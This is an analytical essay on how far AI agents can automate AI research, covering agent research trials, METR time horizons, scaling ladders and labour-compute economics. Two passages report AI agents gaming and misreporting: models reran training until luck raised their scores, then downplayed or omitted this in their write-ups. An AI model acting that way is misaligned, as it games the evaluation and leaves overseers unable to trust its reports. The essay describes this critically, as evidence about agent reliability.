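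The agents in the Kirgis experiment recognised that their papers were weak. They submitted them to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. After being told repeatedly that the data were unconvincing, an experienced researcher would collect better data, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text and carried on. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would hardly have helped. The team's members disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, while others think they became locked into an early view and couldn't make use of criticism.

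When they could not make progress in Epoch AI's test, both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Such a report may be worse for the person in charge than an admission of failure, because she has to repeat part of the work to find out that there is no gain.

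Both tests set a high bar. SDPO is a published success, and a good human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing as effective. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and nobody tested how a person would do on the same questions in six days. These researchers also knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and may have preferred their own approach. But these biases would hardly explain the unspent budgets, or papers so long that no conference would have accepted them.

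The small number of projects is a more serious limitation. One training method and two papers can show that these agents failed at these problems, but they can't establish a success rate for AI research in general. Some failures might also have come from OpenClaw, the software the team used to run the agents, which determines how an agent keeps notes and tracks its time. The team therefore repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding program and saw nearly all of the same failures. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models. Owen and Bye found that AI is still far from automating research, but they add that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

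### Long tasks and vague tasks

The agents' success at engineering agrees with METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks first, so that METR knows how long each one takes a person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

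chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at half of the 40-hour tasks and at 80 percent of the 10-hour tasks. The 40 hours refer to a person's working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

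By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure what the models could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer tasks, some of them more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows from 12 hours to a 40-hour working week in a little over six months.

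The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, an estimated horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

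Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff, who do this work themselves, found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is more relevant to AI research because a company has difficulty improving an ability it can't measure. But rating designs only as useful or not useful can hide progress. If last year's designs were hopeless and this year's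 needed one more round of revision, both would score zero. Philosophy is very different from machine learning, but scoring an argument does require a model to assess reasoning without a test to run.

Everyday work lies between these extremes, and models do much worse at it than METR's main figures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with what companies report from internal use. He estimates that frontier models had an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, based on their scores on a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. By his calculation, this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes).

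OpenAI's October success rates for tasks of two to eight hours give a similar result. If they lie on a curve like METR's, b is about 0.66, the 50 percent horizon is a little over two hours and the 80 percent horizon is about 16 minutes. This low b means length explains relatively little of why these tasks fail. An agent may fail at a ten-minute request because the instructions were vague, it lacked background every colleague has, or the task was impossible. Naam's choice of an 80 percent threshold also makes the gap look especially large. At 50 percent, a working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's horizon.

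METR warns that its main tasks are cleaner than real work, since each comes with full instructions and an automatic score. It found earlier that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring is holistic. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

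### Two readings of the gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents can speed up progress on narrow problems, such as the efficiency of existing systems, but do not expect this to lead to explosive progress or recursive self-improvement across the board. They acknowledge that they are known for this position and that it could influence their research, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

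Anthropic argues that research taste "might be just another AI capability", one that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Like Clark, it adds that progress seldom depends on great ideas and comes mostly from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

There is strong evidence for a gap but little evidence that it is growing. The Kirgis and Epoch AI tests each cover a short period, and the reports on METR's judgement tasks give no earlier results for comparison. Both Kirgis's team and Epoch AI plan to repeat their tests with newer models. So far only Anthropic's next-step study tracks judgement over time. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the odds (wins divided by losses) that the model's proposal beat the researcher's rose from about 1 to about 1.8. Over the same five months, METR's time horizon rose from about 5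 hours to at least 16, which triples the odds of success on any given task if b equals 1. By this crude comparison, judgement improved more slowly than coding ability. That fits both the reading that models are acquiring the skill and the reading that their judgement is falling further behind their coding ability.

Agents' success may also depend on how many resources each attempt takes and how much luck affects its result. Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, yet the agents failed at it, whereas the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment outdid two researchers by a wide margin. The two tasks differed in both respects. When trials are informative and take few resources, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more things. If that is the main reason for the different outcomes, agents will improve wherever companies find smaller experiments that predict the results of large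 ones, even if the agents' judgement stays the same. They would still struggle with tasks that have no score, such as designing a useful evaluation.

Anthropic's point about incremental progress is convincing when it comes to ideas. But somebody has to interpret a result to see what broke, and a layer that still uses standard attention is easy to miss. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a clearly incremental improvement that it already had.

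Anthropic also argues that progress would accelerate even if models never acquired good taste, because each person could direct much more work. This is the best-supported part of its case, since the agents in the Kirgis experiment needed people for judgement but not for engineering. However, how much a person gains depends on how far she can trust the agents' results. If ten agents each report an improvement, but some repeated their runs until they got a lucky result, she has to find out which improvements are real before building on any of them.

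## Deciding which results to scale up

Suppose the researcher's next experiments go well. With two standard attention layers and 22 windowed ones, her small model answers 80 percent of the long-text questions, nearly as many as the standard model, and reaches a lower loss for the same compute. She now wants to use this design in the main pre-training run of the company's next model, which will cost thousands of times as much as her largest test. The company will do that run only once, so it won't train a second copy with standard attention to find out whether she was right.

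### The ladder

Developers reduce the risk by testing a change on a series of increasingly large models, often called a ladder. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta applies a "scaling ladder" to whole models, using each generation to validate the last before training a larger one.

The cost rises steeply because a larger model also needs more training text. If both grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size. By the arithmetic of Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million. A ladder for sparse attention might go up in steps of that size:

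| Parameters | Cost of one run | Number of runs | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 1 | Hundreds | Bugs, the best settings for each version, which version has the lower loss |
| 1.1 billion | 64 | A few | Whether the advantage is shrinking, and what loss to expect at the next size |
| 9 billion | 4,096 | Two | Whether the loss matches the forecast, whether training stays stable, how the change works with others planned for the main run, long-text and reasoning tests after a short post-training |
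| 70 billion | 262,144 | One (the main run) | Whether to continue or go back to a checkpoint |

### Crossing curves

To forecast the next rung from the ones below it, teams use a scaling law, a formula fitted to runs of different sizes. A common form is

reducible loss = A × C^(−α).

C is the compute, A is the reducible loss at C = 1, and α determines how fast that loss falls as C grows. The reducible loss is the part that more compute can remove. Some loss always remains, since no model can predict every word a person will write.

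Suppose the old method follows 2 × C^(−0.10) and the new one 1.8 × C^(−0.09). The new method starts lower but improves more slowly.

| Compute C | Old method | New method | New method compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.800 | 10% better |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.967 | 3.6% better |
| 38,000 | 0.697 | 0.697 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 0.632 | 0.639 | 1% worse |

Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even these small percentage differences are worth a lot of compute. At C = 1, the old method would need 2.9 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, while at C = 100,000 it would need 9 percent less. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that exponents for real language models can be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to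 a 40 percent change in compute.

In real experiments, rankings can reverse over a much smaller increase in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based data set than after 24, while a model with 80 million parameters did clearly better after 24.

The researcher doesn't know the true exponents and has to estimate them. If she has runs at C = 1 and C = 100, an error of 0.9 percent in the second loss shifts the new method's exponent by 0.002, which is enough to change the decision:

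| Estimated exponent of the new method | Curves cross at | Forecast for the new method at C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | 6,500 | 3.3% worse |
| 0.090 | 38,000 | 1% worse |
| 0.092 | 520,000 | 1.3% better |

She also has to estimate the irreducible loss, which is hard to do from small runs because their losses are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it.

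They then used small runs to test whether a transformer should rescale its internal values before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question that had taken researchers almost three years to settle. Pre-norm did better across the sizes they tested. Curves fitted to the same measurements put post-norm ahead at some larger size if each design could have its own irreducible loss, but kept pre-norm ahead if both were assumed to have the same one. They recommended pre-norm, partly because post-norm had been harder to tune at every size. The field had also settled on pre-norm.

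### Other reasons why gains disappear

A comparison of two methods is only fair if both have good settings, and small models are very sensitive to theirs. In the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, 7.9 percent of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. When they tried four settings per model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A team that tunes its own method for weeks and copies the old method's settings from a paper can easily mistake the effect of tuning for an improvement in the method.

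Optimisers are a well-documented example. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many claims of a twofold speed-up came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training up to twice as fast. Optimisers' rankings could also reverse late in training, so comparisons made halfway through are unreliable. After careful tuning, the best new optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser, on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

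Qiu and colleagues suspected that Muon's gain was shrinking because its settings had become worse as the models grew. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and one other setting to the size of the model. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain disappeared quickly. A poor result on a larger model can therefore mislead a company as much as a good result on a smaller one.

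Other changes pass the small tests and then make a large run unstable. Hyper-connections replace the single path that carries information between layers with several parallel ones, which the model learns to mix. They improve results, but when DeepSeek used them in a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss jumped around step 12,000. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the mixing, which had amplified signals by up to 3,000 times. Such effects grow with depth because each layer multiplies the signal it receives. If each layer strengthens a signal by 10 percent, 12 layers triple it, and 84 layers make it 3,000 times as strong. DeepSeek restricted the mixing to weighted averages, which can't amplify signals. This kept the improvement in results but increased training time by 6.7 percent.

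A team can try to provoke this kind of failure before the main run. For a stress test, *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) combined 64 layers, 230 billion parameters (about 6 billion of them used per token) and ten times the usual learning rate. Because the test applies all three at once, a failure wouldn't show which was responsible.

### MiniMax's decision about attention

The Chinese company MiniMax faced almost the same choice as the researcher. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed standard attention with a cheaper kind, and during development the mixture seemed to match standard attention on the usual benchmarks. At a larger scale it turned out to be clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. For a later model, M2, the company tried attention windows in some of the layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results at M2's full size, before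 post-training:

| Test | Standard attention | Windows in some layers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |

A team that ran only the first three tests would have adopted windowed attention. After post-training, the results were more mixed. The windowed version did better in one simulated customer-service test (67.5 against 62.3) but much worse in another (21 against 32.5), so someone had to decide how much each result mattered. MiniMax kept standard attention in every layer.

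The company had also built tests for the weakness it had found in the earlier model. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pre-training, doubts that success on these tests guarantees success at a still larger scale. Sun adds that an experiment run on last month's training data might give the opposite result if repeated on today's data.

The windows may have failed partly because MiniMax added them to a model that had started training with standard attention. According to Sun's analysis, the model had already developed ways of looking up distant text that further training could hardly change. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a mixture of windowed and standard layers that matches or beats standard attention once the model can also learn to ignore everything in a window. However, Sun rules out the lack of this feature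 as the cause of the failure at MiniMax. VentureBeat has since reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, will use a new form of sparse attention.

### Dividing compute between projects

Every test on the ladder takes chips away from another project, and according to Lourie and colleagues, experiments use more compute than the final run when developing a model. Whoever allocates the compute has to weigh the value of each test against the compute it uses.

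Suppose the researcher's change would save 10 percent of the main run's compute if it works. If it fails, it would waste 20 percent, because the engineers would have to go back to an old checkpoint and remove it. Training two 9-billion-parameter models, one with the change and one without, would use about 3 percent of the main run's compute. If this test is reliable, it is worth running when the chance of success is between 31 and 84 percent. Below that range the company should drop the idea, and above it the company should adopt the change without testing it. At a 60 percent chance of success, adopting the change untested would lose 2 percent of the main run's compute on average, while testing it first would save almost 3 percent.

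The calculation is easy, but the 60 percent is someone's opinion. The people who know the most about the change are on the team that wants the compute, and another team may be asking for the same chips with an equally confident estimate. A research manager therefore has to judge the forecasts as well as the methods.

Experiments usually queue for chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the following week Astra-class models used a much smaller share of the chips for reinforcement learning experiments. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

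### Why people still decide

Agents can run the small tests, watch the larger ones and fit the curves. But high-level planning still made up very little of agents' output at OpenAI in August, and people there decide whether to scale up. Epoch AI lists the decision to scale up a post-training method as a separate task because people disagree about how well AI can handle tasks that need taste.

One obstacle is that companies have few outcomes to learn from. A main run may include twenty changes, but it produces only one model, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A company that does two such runs a year gets very little evidence about whether its past decisions were right. Public information doesn't make up for this, because companies keep most of their results secret. *ArchSpace* (2026), which proposes a shared public ladder for new architectures, describes the available records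 of both successful and failed decisions as incomplete. A company's own records are better, but they become less relevant as its data and methods change.

Mistakes also do more damage in the main run, where a bad change can delay a model by weeks, than in a five-minute experiment. Agents have left failed or repeated runs out of their reports, as they did in Epoch AI's test, and a manager who relies on such a report may commit the compute to a lucky result. The manager is accountable for a failed run no matter who or what recommended the change, so companies may keep a person in charge of this decision even after models have become better at it.

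### Better forecasts from small runs

The decision could still become routine if small runs predicted large ones well enough, and forecasts are improving. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a "wind tunnel" that tests every proposed change with the same set of small runs at several sizes. The developers report that they can predict the final loss to within 0.01, and they have automated the judgment of whether a change will scale. The formulas in ArchSpace predict losses at up to ten times the largest compute budget used to fit them, with an average error of 0.32 percent. *Skaling* (2026) adds one term to the usual scaling law, which cuts forecasting errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It can also match the usual law's accuracy with as little as a tenth of the compute for the small runs.

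This is nearly accurate enough to tell the two crossing curves apart. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, the two methods have total losses of 2.332 and 2.339 at C = 100,000. An error of 0.32 percent is about 0.0075, slightly more than the difference between them. The forecasts might still rank the methods correctly if both err in the same direction. Choosing the wrong method when they are this close wastes only about 9 percent of the compute, so a company could use a formula to choose and accept the occasional mistake.

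But a forecast of the loss doesn't cover everything that went wrong at DeepSeek and MiniMax. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their losses are equal, but they checked this on tasks such as simple science questions, which a model with a narrow attention window can also answer. They say their approach doesn't yet work for changes to the data.

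Language models may be able to forecast more than a formula can. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments using about 172,000 GPU-hours in total. They gave Claude Opus 5 some of these records and had it predict how much other changes would help. Its average score for ranking the changes rose from 0.51 without the records to 0.77 with them, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When it had to pick three of 16 candidates, the records reduced the gain it missed by 58 percent on average. In one test setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked the changes better with the records than the strongest did without them.

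So a company's archive of old experiments may be more useful for this purpose than a better model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses such records to train models to propose more effective changes.

The pre-training experiments of Wang and colleagues used models of only 100 to 190 million parameters, and no test covered whether a gain would survive in a much larger model. A company could build that test from the series of model sizes it already trains. Each time it tries a change at the next size up, it gets a record of whether the gain survived, and it has far more of these records than main runs. They would be most useful for the smaller sizes, where a wrong forecast also does the least harm.

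Some post-training changes need so few training examples that a company can test them directly on the large model instead of forecasting their effect. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 5's safety fixes for Opus 4.8.

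## How far faster work speeds up research when compute is limited

Suppose the researcher's agents can now prepare twenty experiments in the time she used to need for five, but her team still has only enough compute to run five. She can choose the best five instead of running whatever is ready, which helps but probably doesn't quadruple her progress. Her overall gain depends on how well extra work can make up for limited compute.

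### Amdahl's law

If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 hours, so the project can never get more than a fivefold speedup.

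If the researcher spends those 20 hours waiting for training runs, the limit of 5 applies only while compute stays the same. If twice as many chips halve the wait, the project takes 18 hours and the gain rises to 5.6. More chips won't help if she spends the 20 hours in meetings.

The law also assumes that she keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. Someone with plenty of help and few chips will work differently. She might have agents check the code three times before a run, or analyse old results more thoroughly before running new experiments. To allow for this, economists treat labour and compute as two inputs and ask how far one can replace the other.

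### Labour and compute as two inputs

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this formula for software progress:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Each quantity is measured relative to a starting level of 1, and compute means research compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or 2.1. If compute also doubles, progress is multiplied by 2.9.

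Labour here means the speed at which everyone at the company works. Four times as many people would achieve less than the same people working four times as fast, because a larger staff has to coordinate more and sometimes duplicates work. Agents running side by side are more like extra staff, so a company can't simply put its agent hours into the formula.

The exponents are educated guesses, and Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. We can check them against spending. A company that got more progress from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries would move money to chips, and if it keeps making such adjustments, each input's share of spending ends up equal to its exponent. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI put compute's share at 59 to 75 percent, which leaves labour an exponent of about 0.33. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,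 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies can't buy all the chips they want, compute matters even more than its share of spending suggests.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which faster work by staff does not affect. The table uses this split.

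| Exponent of labour | Software progress with fourfold labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.33 | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 40 times |

The last row reproduces Anthropic's position. In April 2026 the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4, so the required uplift would be about 40. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, and Greenblatt considers 40 far too high, but an exponent of 0.25 is closer to the spending estimate than his own 0.55 is. He also doubted that the staff were working four times as fast, and guessed at the time that the uplift was 1.55. By his formula, that speeds up software progress by 27 percent and overall progress by 18 percent.

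### When labour can't replace compute

Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, since enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. In another common form, the inputs replace each other less easily:

progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

Four times as much labour now yields 1.7 times the progress, and unlimited labour would yield only 2.2 times. These figures again follow from Amdahl's law, with labour as 55 percent of the work and compute as the 45 percent that doesn't get faster. Under Greenblatt's split between software and training runs, even unlimited labour would then not double overall progress.

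The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to salaries, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ percent more of it per employee. At σ = 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, much as every taxi driver on duty needs one car, and a second driver in the same car carries no extra passengers. Greenblatt's formula has a σ of 1 and the stricter one a σ of 0.5. Both are cases of

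progress = (a × labour^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × compute^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where a is 0.55 and σ = 1 is the limiting case. With compute held fixed, the results are:

| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 12.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.4 | 35 | No limit |

Whether σ is 0.5 or 2 makes fairly little difference for a fourfold gain in labour, but it makes a 16-fold difference for a hundredfold gain, and much larger gains are conceivable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. Once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, the company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor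 of ten.

The limit of 2.2 also rises as compute grows. Research compute is now tripling every year, according to Kwa (2026). After a year of this growth with the same staff, labour would be the scarcer input, and quadrupling it would multiply progress by 2.4 instead of 1.7, even at σ = 0.5.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for the importance of labour by imagining a company with as much compute as today's leaders but fewer and slower researchers. The claim is that anyone who expects this company to fall far behind should also expect one with many more and faster researchers to pull far ahead. This doesn't follow if labour and compute are poor substitutes. At σ = 0.5, a company with a tenth of the labour progresses at 17 percent of the normal speed, but one with ten times the labour progresses only twice as fast as normal. At σ = 1, the figures are 28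 percent and 3.5 times. So believing that the slow company would do badly is compatible with either value of σ.

### What eight times as much code implies

All of these formulas require knowing how much labour has really increased. Kwa tries to infer this from Anthropic's count of lines of code per person, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that people divide their time sensibly. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, a researcher's uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

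This σ describes the trade-off within a researcher's day, not the one between labour and compute, and it turns out to have little effect on the answer:

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and researchers' other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend the hours they save on the other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become 23 times as productive. If the two are good substitutes, researchers code for most of the day, and a much smaller gain per hour gives the same total. If each depends strictly on the other (σ = 0), useful code could at most double, so this case can't explain the observed eightfold increase.

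An uplift of 2.8 makes software progress 1.8 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula and 1.55 times as fast by the stricter one. Both figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace. Kwa counts only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be 3.2.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code has kept its value. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks done with AI as on tasks done without it. Dividing by 1.83, the middle of that range, would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. The uplift is also lower if AI mostly speeds up routine code. In a version of the model that allows for this, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 before correcting for the extra lines and 1.8 to 2.1 afterwards.

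Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and newer models don't seem much wordier, yet output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level then to 8 times in the spring. But newer models may have led people to write code they barely need. Kwa's own colleagues, for example, have built web pages for following their agents and redone a whole project's statistics for a single check. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of the rest is nearly worthless, the increase in output shrinks from 8 times to 2.7 times, and the uplift to 1.6 times.

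People may also code more because it has become fun, in which case how they spend their time is weaker evidence of what is useful. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The method has become harder to defend since he published it in July. By September, Anthropic's count had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level, for which the same formula gives an uplift of 6.7. The result now also depends heavily on σ, whose effects cancel out only when output rises about 7.4 times (e²). At 45 times, the uplift is 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2. An uplift of 3.7 would require coding to be 550 times as fast per hour as before AI, which suggests that lines of code are no longer a usable measure of labour.

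### Estimates from company data

A good measurement of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, would settle much of the argument about compute limits. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and the more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher σ must be. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

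They then repeated the analysis, counting near-frontier experiments instead of total computation. Researchers may need a certain number of these experiments, rather than a certain amount of computation, because a convincing test has to grow as frontier models grow. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

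The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose a company's salaries double, computation becomes ten times cheaper, and the company buys 2,300 times as much of it for an unchanged number of staff. Labour now costs 20 times as much relative to computation, and the size of the company's response implies that σ is about 2.6. But if a frontier training run has also become 2,300 times as large, the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Each one now costs 115 times as much relative to salaries, and the company hasn't cut back on them, so by this measure σ is 0.

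The data are too thin to decide between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate with a very different ratio, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

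The high estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, and at values below 1, even unlimited labour can't make up for limited compute. Whitfill and Wu call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but these two values have opposite implications for whether labour alone is enough.

Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The value comes from an Epoch AI model of automation, and similar models rely on estimates of how well machines replace workers across the economy. Tadepalli's σ also describes how well AI systems' work replaces people's, and the paper's model leaves out compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive.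 In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham add that the evidence for bottlenecks in compute, data or experiments is not overwhelming.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter either. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With a tenth of the compute and equal labour, a company would progress at 35 percent of the leader's speed by Greenblatt's formula and at 20 percent by the stricter one. But smaller companies can also adopt published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so their results don't show how fast they would advance on their own.

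A company could get better evidence from an experiment that gives teams random amounts of staff and compute and compares their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Labour can also make each chip more productive. In the formulas, halving the compute that each experiment uses has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

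Running smaller tests saves the most compute. If a run at a thousandth of frontier scale predicts the frontier result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. But if the frontier model then grows tenfold and tests must grow in proportion, the same chips can run only a tenth as many. To keep running as many tests, researchers have to get better at predicting large runs from small ones. If better scaling laws cut the compute needed for every experiment to a tenth, software progress would be 2.8 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula.

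Small experiments are unlikely to make up for a shortage of compute, because some of the most valuable methods show little benefit in small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, since a few methods save more compute as scale increases. Cunningham and colleagues cite its estimates that pre-training methods improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. A company that tested only small models might have rejected some of the best ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. Agents can inspect data without training anything, but finding out whether new data help still requires training a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*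 (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which leaves researchers little room to work around a shortage.

A company can also choose its experiments better. If better choices raise the share of experiments that give a useful result from 10 to 15 percent, the same chips produce 1.5 times as many useful results. By Greenblatt's formula, progress then rises by 20 percent. However, agents are still much less reliable at choosing experiments than at coding. Even perfect choices could produce at most ten times as many useful results in this example, and an experiment is hardly worth running if everyone can predict its outcome.

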